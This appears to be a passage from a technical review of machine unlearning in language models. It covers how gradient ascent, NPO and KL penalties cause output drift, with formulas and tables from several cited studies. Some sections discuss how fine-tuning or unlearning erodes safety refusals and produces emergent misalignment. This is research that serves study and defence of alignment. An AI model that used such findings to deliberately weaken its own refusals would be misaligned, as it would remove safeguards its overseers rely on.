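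An update moves the model's parameters by a vector $d$, with one entry per parameter. If the developer computed $d$ to remove concept A, its effect on the prediction loss for concept B is approximately

$$L_B(\theta+d)-L_B(\theta)\approx g_B\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H_B\,d$$

The gradient $g_B$ points in the direction in which B's loss rises fastest. The matrix of second derivatives, $H_B$, or curvature, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move.

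Gradient ascent uses $d=\eta g_A$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the first term becomes $\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$. When the two gradients point in similar directions, forgetting A also raises the loss on B, an effect called interference. For example, in a model with two parameters, if $g_A=(1,0)$, $g_B=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\eta=0.01$, the first term raises B's loss by 0.006. If $g_B$ is $(0,0.8)$ instead, the gradients are at right angles and the first term is zero, but a curvature of 10 along the first parameter would still raise B's loss by 0.0005.

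In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the first term to predict which data an unlearning step will harm. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented TOFU authors, then applied gradient ascent to five of the ten. In a second run, the forget set also contained five facts per author that the model had never seen. The table gives the probability of the correct answer after 60 steps.

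| Questions | Before | Forget set of learned facts | Forget set with unseen facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out of the forget set | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unseen facts barely improved forgetting but did much more damage to answers about other authors. The inner products are consistent with this result, since the gradient on unseen facts overlapped with the gradient on retained questions far more than the gradient on learned facts did. Kim and colleagues argue that there is nothing specific to erase for an unseen fact, so the update acts on whatever the model uses to answer questions in general.

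In the first run, unlearning did not noticeably do more damage to similar concepts. Facts left out of the forget set but about the same people as the forgotten ones deteriorated only about as much as facts about other people, possibly because facts about the same person need not have aligned gradients.

Kim and colleagues present the inner product as a way to predict the sign and ordering of effects for a single step, and they recompute it at every step. A value computed only at the start would have predicted the size of the damage poorly. In the first run, the probability for other authors fell from 0.995 to 0.991 after 12 steps, but to 0.749 after 36. This is partly because gradient ascent updates start small and grow as the model becomes less certain. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to the answer's score has size $1-p$, which is 0.005 when $p$ is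 0.995 and 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5.

The curvature term matters most when earlier training has already minimised the loss on B. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, studies a model that first learned private facts and then went through safety training to refuse prompts about them. The developer later wants to remove the facts. For a gradient-ascent step of size $\alpha$ in direction $d$, the safety loss $L_S$ changes by

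$$\alpha\,\langle\nabla L_S,\,d\rangle+\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,d^{\top}\nabla^2L_S\,d+O(\alpha^3\|d\|^3)$$

By Sweeney's proposition, the safety loss rises to second order if safety training has made the first term small and the curvature along $d$ is positive. Doubling the step then roughly quadruples the harm. If the first term is large and negative, the step could lower the safety loss. If the curvature is zero, the formula predicts no harm at this order.

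The proposition does not specify the size of the harm, which Sweeney leaves to experiment. In tests on three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, gradient ascent on the private facts badly weakened refusals. The models' preference for refusing over complying, measured in log-probability, ended up far below that of models that had the same safety training but had never learned the facts. The proposition predicts a change in this direction, but general damage from gradient ascent could also cause it.

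### From one update to many

KL divergence from the reference model has no first-order term at all. It is zero when the two models are identical and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The leading term is

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,d^{\top}F\,d,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p\,(\nabla\log p)^{\top}\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the test prompts and over tokens drawn from the reference model. $F$ is called the Fisher information matrix. The product $d^{\top}F\,d$ is the average squared change in log-probability that the update causes, to first order, and the divergence is half of it.

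This formula and the loss formula agree in the special case where the loss on B uses answers sampled from the reference model. Then $g_B$ averages to zero, $H_B$ equals $F$, and the rise in loss is exactly the KL divergence.

After $n$ identical updates the parameters have moved by $nd$, so the divergence is $n^2$ times that of one update. If the updates point in unrelated directions, the products between different updates average out and the divergence grows only in proportion to $n$. Between these extremes, suppose every update costs $c$ nats and every pair of updates has an overlap $\rho$, which is the cosine of the angle between them as weighted by $F$. The total is then

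$$c\,\big[n+n(n-1)\rho\big]$$

With $c=0.0001$ nats, the divergence grows as follows.

| Updates | Same direction ($\rho=1$) | Slight overlap ($\rho=0.1$) | Unrelated directions ($\rho=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.0058 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.109 | 0.01 |

Even if updates overlap only slightly in direction, their shared movement eventually accounts for most of the drift. Unlearning updates should overlap considerably because each one makes the same answers less probable, though the random choice of examples in each batch adds some unrelated movement. If the learning rate is constant, an evaluator can use early checkpoints to see how divergence grows. Divergence that quadruples when the number of steps doubles suggests steady movement in one direction, while divergence that only doubles suggests random movement.

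The approximation fails sooner on some prompts than on others. Suppose a model starts its refusal with "I" with probability 0.999, and unlearning lowers that token's logit by 5 relative to the others. The probability falls to 0.87. With this logit as the only parameter, the Fisher formula gives a divergence of 0.012 nats, but the true value is 0.13. When a refusal is nearly certain, small changes in the logits barely alter its probability, so early measurements understate the effect of a larger change.

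### Drift in weights and drift in outputs

"Drift" sometimes means the distance that the parameters have moved, which this section calls parameter drift. Output drift is the divergence between output distributions. Parameter drift can occur without any output drift. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, together with all their connections, changes many parameters but leaves every output the same.

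The Fisher matrix shows why the direction of movement matters so much. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculate what happens when the parameters move a distance $\eta$ in a completely random direction. In a model with $N$ parameters, the expected divergence is about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2N}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. If a model has a billion parameters and only ten directions affect refusals, all equally, then a random movement causes, on average, one hundred-millionth as much drift as an equally long movement along one of those ten directions.

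Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's parameters in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* and used ROUGE to measure how well the model still reproduced reference texts. Their highest noise level, 2%, did little harm, and most of it showed up only on the broadest of the three tests. The score went from 0.8965 to 0.8958 on TOFU and did not change on questions about Harry Potter, but it fell from 0.7643 to 0.7320 on a broader collection of texts that they had generated to reflect the model's training data.

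A small parameter distance is therefore weak evidence that a model still behaves as before. Limiting that distance can reduce output drift, but a small change in a direction that strongly affects outputs may alter refusals more than a large change in another direction. The Fisher formula accounts for both distance and direction, but the full matrix is far too large to compute for a language model.

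### Whether the change is gradual or sudden

Several studies of fine-tuning report that a model stays stable for many steps and then changes abruptly. Most of these studies trained models on harmful or risky examples, and none tested unlearning. If unlearning refusals also causes sudden changes, the last checkpoint that passed a safety test might be only a few steps from one that fails badly.

Some apparent jumps in drift come from how it is measured. Suppose the probability that a model begins a refusal with "I" falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1, while the probability that it begins a compliant answer with "Sure" rises by the same amount. With random sampling, the refusal rate also falls steadily. If the model always takes the most probable token, the refusal rate stays at 100% until the two probabilities cross, then drops to zero.

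*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold and Schäfer, 2024) adapts methods that physicists use to detect phase transitions, such as water turning to ice. It looks for abrupt changes in statistical distances between output distributions, estimated from next-token probabilities, so it doesn't need to choose a particular behaviour in advance. The distances have to compare neighbouring checkpoints, because divergence from the starting model rises ever more steeply even when the model changes steadily. Under the same steady change, divergence between neighbouring checkpoints stays about the same, so a peak in it is better evidence of a transition.

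An evaluator can estimate how much of the change at a peak concerns safety, which the peak alone does not show. A judge sorts each reply into a few categories, such as refusing and complying, and the evaluator computes the divergence between the two models' category frequencies. Sorting cannot increase a divergence, so dividing this result by the total divergence gives a share between 0 and 1. In the first-token example, where the total is 0.48 nats, treating "Sure" as compliance and everything else as refusal captures 85% of the change. In the alternative case, where the model mostly reworded its refusals, the total is the same but the share is only 3%.

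Springer and colleagues argue that sudden failures are the visible part of a smooth curve. They consider training that starts out harmless, because its first update is nearly at right angles to the few directions that matter for safety. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and the model follows this gradient downhill for a time $t$, the movement is

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)=-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3)$$

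The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. The second term describes how the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path, which can move the model in those directions. This movement grows with $t^2$, and the divergence grows with the square of the movement, so the divergence grows with at least the fourth power of training time. If it grows with exactly the fourth power, the divergence halfway through a run is a sixteenth of its final value. If the first update already moves the model in a sensitive direction, movement there grows with $t$ and the divergence with $t^2$. This is more likely for refusals that unlearning targets directly.

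Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable, but their proof relies on the assumption that the path bends towards the sensitive directions. They didn't measure that bending in a real model because it required too much computation. They also assume, for simplicity, that the aligned model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers, so any divergence counts as a loss of safety. An appendix relaxes this assumption. Real models fall short of that ideal. Mistral originally refused only 28% of Mushtaq and colleagues' privacy prompts, so some changes in its responses to them could be improvements.

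Their experiments test the geometry rather than the growth over time. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and estimated the overlap score $d^{\top}F\,d$ from the change in weights and 100 safe answers. When they trained all the weights, the score was high for explicitly harmful data and for risky financial or medical advice, and low for ordinary data. The exception was a set of harmless-looking examples selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones. These examples made the models more harmful, but their score did not clearly stand out. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, the score showed no clear relation to harm.

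A fourth-power curve plotted from checkpoints would not prove that there is bending either. Training often begins with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises steadily from zero. Steady movement in one direction then covers a distance proportional to $t^2$, which produces a fourth-power curve without any bending. A test for bending would have to keep the learning rate constant or plot divergence against the sum of the learning rates so far.

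Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question in *An Emergent Mirage* whether the reported transitions are robust. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in alternating phases on risky and safe answers to the same financial questions. At intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

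Rao and colleagues found that misalignment appeared quickly, as in earlier work. Training on about 40 safe examples then seemed to remove it, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky answers again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could be misaligned again, so much of the apparent recovery had depended on this superficial difference.

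They also checked the LoRA weights for a sign of transition used in an earlier study. At each step, they measured the cosine between the direction to the weights five steps earlier and the direction to the weights five steps later. The cosine is −1 on a straight path, where divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, and +1 if the path reverses. During the first risky phase, the cosine spiked near step 200, but misaligned answers rose at a different time. In later phases, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

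These results come mainly from one model and one dataset, and Rao and colleagues do not conclude that emergent misalignment is unreal. But their findings weaken the case for using a bend in the weights as a warning of a change in behaviour. They may also provide little evidence about refusals, because the same training had no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a test made up of harmful requests.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured misalignment rates also depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can mix misalignment with lost ability. In their tests of eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates behaved very differently. A jump in one such rate is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the model's output distribution, and an evaluator would do better to plot the divergence between neighbouring checkpoints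 next to the behavioural score.

### Gradient ascent and NPO over long runs

Zhang and colleagues' proof for logistic regression, with its linear growth under gradient ascent and logarithmic growth under NPO, concerns parameter drift. The weight $W$ in the NPO gradient explains the difference. If the log-probability of a forgotten answer has fallen by $s$ since the start, then

$$W=\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta s}}$$

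Suppose a full-strength update always lowers the log-probability by 0.1. Gradient ascent lowers it by 10 after 100 steps and by 100 after 1,000. NPO multiplies each update by $W$, so with $\beta=1$ the total drop is about 2.9 after 100 steps and 5.3 after 1,000. The drop grows logarithmically because $W$ shrinks exponentially as the log-probability falls.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that gradient ascent never converges for the same kind of classifier. They assume that different training inputs barely overlap, which simplifies the algebra but removes most of the interference between examples. The inputs to a language model, however, share vocabulary, grammar and nearly all the network's parameters. The proof therefore explains why gradient ascent does not stop by itself, but it can't be used to predict how much damage other concepts will suffer.

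In later experiments with language models, NPO also did its damage more slowly. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, created 600 synthetic items of personal, copyrighted and harmful content and trained language models on them. They then removed 300 of the items one request at a time. The table gives their score for retained items, which combines answer probability, word overlap and token accuracy. A score of 1 means the model performs as well as one trained only on the retained items, and 0 means nothing useful is left.

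| Model and method | 60 requests | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO with KL penalty | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

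NPO lasted longer than gradient ascent on both models, but on Llama it still ruined most retained answers within 60 requests. Adding a KL penalty on retained text helped more on Llama than switching from gradient ascent to NPO. The penalty alone was not enough, since gradient ascent with the same kind of penalty scored zero on Llama throughout.

Much of the damage again did not show up on general benchmarks. After 300 requests, the NPO version of Llama scored 0.09 on retained items but 58.4% on MMLU, where the model trained only on retained items scored 66.0%.

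Damage also doesn't have to increase with every request. Gradient difference, which includes a retain loss, scored 0.01 on Llama after 60 requests and 0.48 after 300. The growth formulas above describe movement away from the reference, but the retain loss can pull the model back towards it.

### Why later requests can do more damage

Deletion requests usually arrive over months, so a developer may have to apply unlearning to the same model many times. Xu and colleagues found that gradient ascent sharply reduced both forget and retain accuracy on Llama-3-8B after 25 successive requests, while a single removal had little effect. They note that other researchers have reported similar failures in image models. But more requests also mean more updates, so this comparison does not show that spreading unlearning over several requests is harmful in itself.

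Wuerkaixi and colleagues distinguish two causes of growing drift over repeated requests. In accumulative decline, each request reduces the model's general ability a little, and the losses add up. In cascading degradation, earlier requests partly erase material that later requests will target, so applying the full procedure to that material changes the model more than necessary.

The size of the gradient helps explain the second cause. If earlier requests have lowered an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the factor $1-p$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, so the next request begins with updates about five times as strong on an answer that needs less forgetting. NPO's weight $W$ doesn't prevent this if the developer takes a new frozen copy for each request, because $W$ then starts at 1 again.

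Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression with two related datasets. Unlearning the second dataset changes the model more if the model has already unlearned the first. They describe the result as a larger change in parameters, but they weight that change by the inputs:

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_{X^{\top}X}=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(x_i\cdot\Delta\theta)^2}$$

Each term is the change in the classifier's score for one example, so the proof is about a form of output drift on the dataset being unlearned. It doesn't cover the effect on unrelated data.

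For language models, the evidence comes from experiments. Wuerkaixi and colleagues divided TOFU authors into five groups and removed them one after another, using NPO with an ordinary training loss on retained examples. Answers about later groups became much less probable even before those groups were removed. They also removed each group from the original model in a separate run, stopping at a similar level of forgetting. Each removal reduced general ability more in the sequence than in the separate run, and the gap widened from group to group. Because the levels of forgetting were matched, more thorough forgetting in the sequence cannot explain the greater loss.

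They also tested many methods on the five removals with a smaller model, Phi-1.5. The table shows their combined measure of general ability, which was 0.524 before the first removal. The last column shows the word overlap with the forgotten answers after the fifth removal. They consider an overlap of about 0.35 sufficient.

| Method | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | Final overlap |
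|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.477 | 0.443 | 0.349 | 0.225 | 0.081 | 0.103 |
| NPO | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.465 | 0.426 | 0.382 | 0.403 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.482 | 0.447 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.184 | 0.323 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.473 | 0.447 | 0.396 | 0.335 | 0.279 | 0.365 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.331 |

With a retain loss, NPO lost 0.04 on the first removal and 0.12 on the fifth, although the standard methods halved their learning rate after every removal. NPO alone had hardly forgotten anything after the first removal, with a word overlap of 0.84, which may explain why it seems gentler.

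Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method, ALKN, addresses cascading degradation by setting milder targets for material that the model has partly forgotten. It addresses accumulative decline by steering each request towards parameters that earlier requests have not changed much. When they removed the milder targets, the final score fell from 0.453 to 0.335, so adjusting the strength of unlearning accounted for much of the benefit.

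Xu and colleagues emphasise requests that repeat content. If $n$ requests contain nearly the same text, their gradients are nearly aligned and the parameters move about $n$ times as far as they would for one request. By the Fisher formula, the divergence would grow with $n^2$. Their method, FIT, therefore filters out text that resembles earlier requests, unless leaving it out would noticeably change the loss. It also chooses a gentler or stronger unlearning method for each request and updates only a quarter of the layers.

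Removing parts of FIT suggests which causes matter. On Llama-3-8B, the score for retained items after 300 requests was 0.71 with full FIT, 0.63 without the filter, and 0.07 without the adaptive choice of method. Repeated text contributed to the damage, at least in this dataset, but the strength of the unlearning method mattered far more.

All these sequences removed facts or texts, so they don't show what happens when a developer unlearns refusals on one subject after another. Cascading degradation seems likely there too, because unlearning physical-safety refusals also removed most cybersecurity refusals in Mushtaq and colleagues' models. A later request to unlearn cybersecurity refusals would start with a model that has few left.

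The choice of reference also affects how much of the accumulated drift a developer can see. If each of five requests moves a model 0.01 nats from the previous version in the same direction, a developer who compares only neighbouring versions will measure 0.01 nats each time, but by the Fisher formula the final model is about 0.25 nats from the original. The baseline for a series of requests should therefore remain the aligned reference model from before the first request.

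## Separating avoidable drift from the change forgetting requires

A developer who finds drift after unlearning needs to know how much of it was required for forgetting. If all of it was, the developer could reduce drift only by making the model forget less. Otherwise, the developer could undo the excess drift without undoing the forgetting.

On the target itself, any goal for forgetting sets a minimum amount of change. Suppose an image generator puts a horse in 40% of its pictures of cowboys, and a developer wants to lower this to 10%. The smallest possible reverse KL divergence between the new model and the original is

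$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}\approx 0.23\text{ nats}$$

The minimum divergence is 0.23 nats, which a model reaches if it draws horses less often but otherwise draws both horse pictures and other pictures as before. Any divergence above that is avoidable. Qwen's lost refusals on physical safety likewise imply a minimum forward KL of 1.57 nats.

In principle, forgetting requires no change in outputs on inputs other than the targeted prompts, because a model could change its replies to those prompts alone. In practice, interference causes some drift on other inputs, and experiments are needed to determine how much of it is unavoidable.

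### Recoverable drift

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, define recoverable drift as change that a developer can reverse while the model still meets every threshold for forgetting. They give each fact $u$ a score:

$$S_u(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\theta(a\mid q)-\ell_\theta(a\mid\bar q)\big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer $a$, $q$ is a question about the fact, and $\bar q$ is a matched question that leaves out the relation to be forgotten. The threshold $b_u$ is the original model's score minus $\ln 2$. If a one-token answer has probability 0.8 after $q$ and 0.1 after $\bar q$, the ratio is 8, and unlearning must lower it to 4 or less.

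Because the score is relative, a model could also pass by raising the second probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaving the first at 0.8. It would still answer the real question as well as before, so a low score needs support from separate tests of forgetting.

Their drift measure is the forward KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$, averaged over a fixed set of contexts unrelated to the target:

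$$D_B(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Each context $s$ consists of a prompt and the start of a reply, so the measure also covers later tokens. Unlearning then becomes a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta\ D_B(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S_u(\theta)\le b_u\ \text{ for every fact } u$$

The solution's drift is the amount that forgetting requires under this definition. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large language model. But if two models both meet the thresholds and one has less drift, the other model's extra drift was avoidable.

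To look for such pairs, Chen and colleagues took checkpoints from several unlearning methods and fine-tuned a copy of each back towards the original model. The copies generally forgot about as much as the checkpoints they came from but showed less internal displacement, which is the change in one layer's activations along directions that matter for retained text. The gain in retained ability varied between methods. Because internal displacement measures activations rather than outputs, this comparison is only indirect evidence about output distributions.

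### Propose, then project

Their own method, propose-then-project unlearning, first edits the model until it meets the thresholds and then reduces the drift.

The first stage changes weights in three consecutive layers. It finds directions that lower the fact scores, uses the Fisher approximation to estimate how much drift each would cause, and solves for the edit with the least estimated drift. Suppose moving either of two parameters by the same amount lowers a score equally, but moving them by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ causes a drift of $\tfrac12(9\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2)$. Lowering the score by $\ln 2$ with equal movements causes 0.60 nats of drift. The minimum is 0.22 nats, reached when the first parameter contributes 10% of the reduction and the second 90%, so nearly two thirds of the drift from equal movements was avoidable.

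These estimates hold only for small edits, so each round aims to lower a score by at most 0.25. Within a round, the method edits the attention weights first. This changes the input to the feed-forward weights, so the method recalculates everything before editing them. It tests each edit on the actual model. If the estimate was far off, or if a fact that had met its threshold no longer does, it rejects the edit and tries a smaller one.

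The second stage trains the model towards a mixture of its current distribution and the original one:

$$q_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,\pi_{\theta_t}+\alpha_t\,\pi_0$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.5. In the first-token example, the original model gives "I" a probability of 0.90 and the unlearned model gives it 0.45, so the first target is 0.675. Matching this mixture exactly would lower the forward KL from 0.48 to 0.16 nats. The method keeps the new model only if every fact still meets its threshold and $D_B$ has fallen. Otherwise, it returns to the previous model and takes a smaller step.

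Because $D_B$ is an average, the method can accept a step that raises drift on dangerous prompts if drift falls enough on ordinary ones. A developer who cares about refusals could prevent this with a separate limit for each subject.

### How much the second stage recovered

Chen and colleagues tested the method on RWKU, WMDP and the Harry Potter part of MUSE. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RWKU scores measure word overlap with the correct answers on both plain questions and prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts. The other columns show accuracy in percent.

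| Method | RWKU questions | RWKU attacks | MMLU after RWKU | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU after WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.42 | 69.83 | 68.37 | 72.74 | 47.35 | 68.37 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 29.10 | 26.89 | 60.29 | 38.38 | 35.32 | 58.37 |
| RMU | 23.84 | 21.30 | 54.71 | 32.52 | 32.75 | 53.43 |
| Attention smoothing | 10.62 | 26.80 | 60.89 | 27.45 | 32.48 | 57.74 |
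| Propose-then-project | 13.08 | 15.20 | 65.54 | 28.14 | 29.84 | 63.80 |

They report 81.22% to 91.03% forgetting, with 94.20% of non-target utility kept on average. The underlying scores show that forgetting is the percentage reduction in benchmark scores (measured down to the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP) and utility is the share of MMLU accuracy kept. The strongest competitor's forgetting ranges from 80.70% to 87.93%. On RWKU, attention smoothing removed more than their method did, about 85% compared with 81%, but their method kept more MMLU accuracy and resisted the extraction prompts better.

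A method can always keep more utility by forgetting less, so comparisons are more informative when the methods are matched on how much they forget. In these comparisons, propose-then-project kept 93.32% to 95.86% of utility, which was more than its competitors kept, and it stayed closer to the original model than they did.

Removing parts of the method gives a rough idea of how much damage was avoidable. The WMDP column averages biology and cybersecurity.

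| Version | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.05 | 68.37 |
| First stage only | 29.23 | 57.92 |
| Both stages | 28.99 | 63.80 |
| Both stages, no thresholds in the second | 44.62 | 64.84 |

The first stage lowered MMLU accuracy by 10.5 points. The second stage recovered 5.9 points without weakening the forgetting, so at least 56% of the loss was avoidable. The remaining 4.6 points may not all be necessary for forgetting. Without thresholds, the second stage could have returned fully to the original model, but accuracy still ended 3.5 points below the original. Some of the remaining loss may therefore come from imperfect recovery training. These figures are for accuracy, and the avoidable share of the divergence could be different.

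A model pulled back towards the original might also relearn the deleted facts more easily. Chen and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the unlearned models on harmless data. After 32 steps, their model kept 70.23% of its forgetting, compared with 62.33% for RMU and 17.17% for attention smoothing. A version with the same KL training but no thresholds kept 48.42%, so the thresholds also seem to protect against relearning, at least for a short attack.

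All three benchmarks test knowledge or copied text, while MMLU and GPT-4o's fluency ratings measure what the model should keep. According to the overview of the method, the second stage reduces excessive refusal, but the main results include no refusal score. If the non-target contexts are ordinary questions, the second stage would not directly restore refusals. A developer could add dangerous prompts from every non-target subject. Mushtaq and colleagues partly repaired the damage in a similar way, by adding refusals to their retain set. To unlearn refusals, the developer would also have to replace the fact score with a measure of how often the model refuses target prompts.

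### Why a KL penalty can fail

The more common way to limit drift is to add a KL penalty to the unlearning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{retain set}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much added drift a given amount of forgetting can offset in the loss. With gradient ascent and $\lambda=1$, lowering a forgotten answer's log-probability from −10 to −30 improves the loss by 20, which outweighs almost 20 nats of added drift on retained text. The answer's probability was already below one in 20,000, so lowering it further makes no practical difference to forgetting. With a threshold, further decreases no longer improve the loss once the model has forgotten enough.

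Even a penalty that works acts only on the retain texts the developer supplies. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of both problems in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They made the model Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code over a series of requests, then tested it on the retain set and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the column headings give the number of requests and the learning rate.

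| Method | Retain set (100, $3\times10^{-5}$) | Maths (100, $3\times10^{-5}$) | Maths (100, $5\times10^{-6}$) | Maths (100, $3\times10^{-6}$) | Maths (6, $3\times10^{-5}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Gradient difference | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 37.8 |
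| NPO | 37.9 | 1.0 | 37.5 | 38.7 | 24.7 |
| NPO with KL | 55.9 | 1.4 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 32.2 |

In the two harshest settings, gradient ascent left mathematics accuracy at zero with or without the penalty. The penalty was too weak to counteract gradient ascent. Limited coverage can't be the main reason, because the model also failed on the retain set that the penalty was supposed to protect.

The NPO results at the highest learning rate are better evidence of limited coverage. The penalty raised accuracy on the retain set from 37.9% to 55.9%, most of the way back to the original 65.5%, but accuracy on mathematics rose only from 1.0% to 1.4%. A developer who measured only the retain set would have missed that the model had lost nearly all its mathematical ability. Refusal behavior could also be lost unnoticed if the retain set contains no refusals.

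The penalty was more useful after only six requests, when it raised mathematics accuracy with NPO from 24.7% to 32.2%. With gradient ascent in the same setting, it raised retain-set accuracy from 36.1% to 41.5% but lowered mathematics accuracy from 5.8% to 2.0%.

Some of this damage was reversible, but not in the sense Chen and colleagues require. After 100 unlearning requests at the middle learning rate, fine-tuning on the forget set raised the mathematics score of the model trained by gradient ascent with KL from zero to 40.7%, slightly above the original model's score. It also restored accuracy on the forget set to 81.1%, so the developer would have recovered the mathematical ability by undoing the forgetting. At the highest learning rate, the same fine-tuning left the mathematics score at zero.

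Repairing a model with unrelated data can also bring forgotten text back. In a similar gradient-ascent run, Xu, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on unrelated text, using as many examples as the forget set contained. Accuracy on the forget set rose from zero to 65.7%. A developer who repairs drift on harmless prompts therefore has to keep testing whether the forgotten text has returned.

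They also tested RMU and three other methods. UnDIAL trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions, AltPO combines negative and positive feedback on answers, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem. At the middle learning rate, the four methods kept 36% to 49% accuracy on the retain set, compared with 6% for gradient ascent with KL. At the highest rate, they kept only 5% to 18%. PDU had the lowest retain accuracy at both rates, though it also forgot the most. Constraining the optimization therefore does not prevent collapse by itself. These tests did not cover mathematics.

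### Thresholds for several targets

Research on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, makes the difference between weights and thresholds clearer. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, keep the new model $p$ as close as possible to the original $q$ while requiring a minimum distance from each unwanted distribution $q_u^i$:

$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_u^i)\ge b_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

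They also study versions with forward KL and with a limit on how often the model generates unwanted content. Under suitable conditions, for any achievable set of thresholds, some set of penalty weights gives the same solution, but those weights are hard to find in practice. A developer can set a threshold to the amount of separation they want, while a weight only sets the rate at which the model can trade separation for closeness to the original.

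This distinction matters most when there are several targets, because some are harder to forget than others. If every target has the same weight, a weight large enough for the hardest one changes the model more than the easy ones require. Khalafi and colleagues removed three memorised photographs from a face generator, using an algorithm that raised the weight on photographs that were hard to forget and lowered it on easy ones. At the same level of forgetting for the least-forgotten photograph, their model changed less than one with equal weights. For refusals, this suggests setting a separate target for each subject the developer wants the model to discuss, rather than one weight for all of them.

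The network may be unable to represent the ideal solution if retained and unwanted concepts are closely entangled, if the thresholds are very strict, or if training can adjust only a small set of added weights. Signs of this include thresholds that the model never meets and quality on retained concepts that drops sharply as the thresholds tighten. Some of the drift is then unavoidable for that network and training method, even though a more flexible model could avoid it.

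### The finding behind the approach

The idea of pulling a model back towards the original comes from research on learning new tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on given answers, with reinforcement learning, which samples the model's own answers and rewards correct ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on unrelated benchmarks.

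Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task. They also found that forgetting depended on the forward KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

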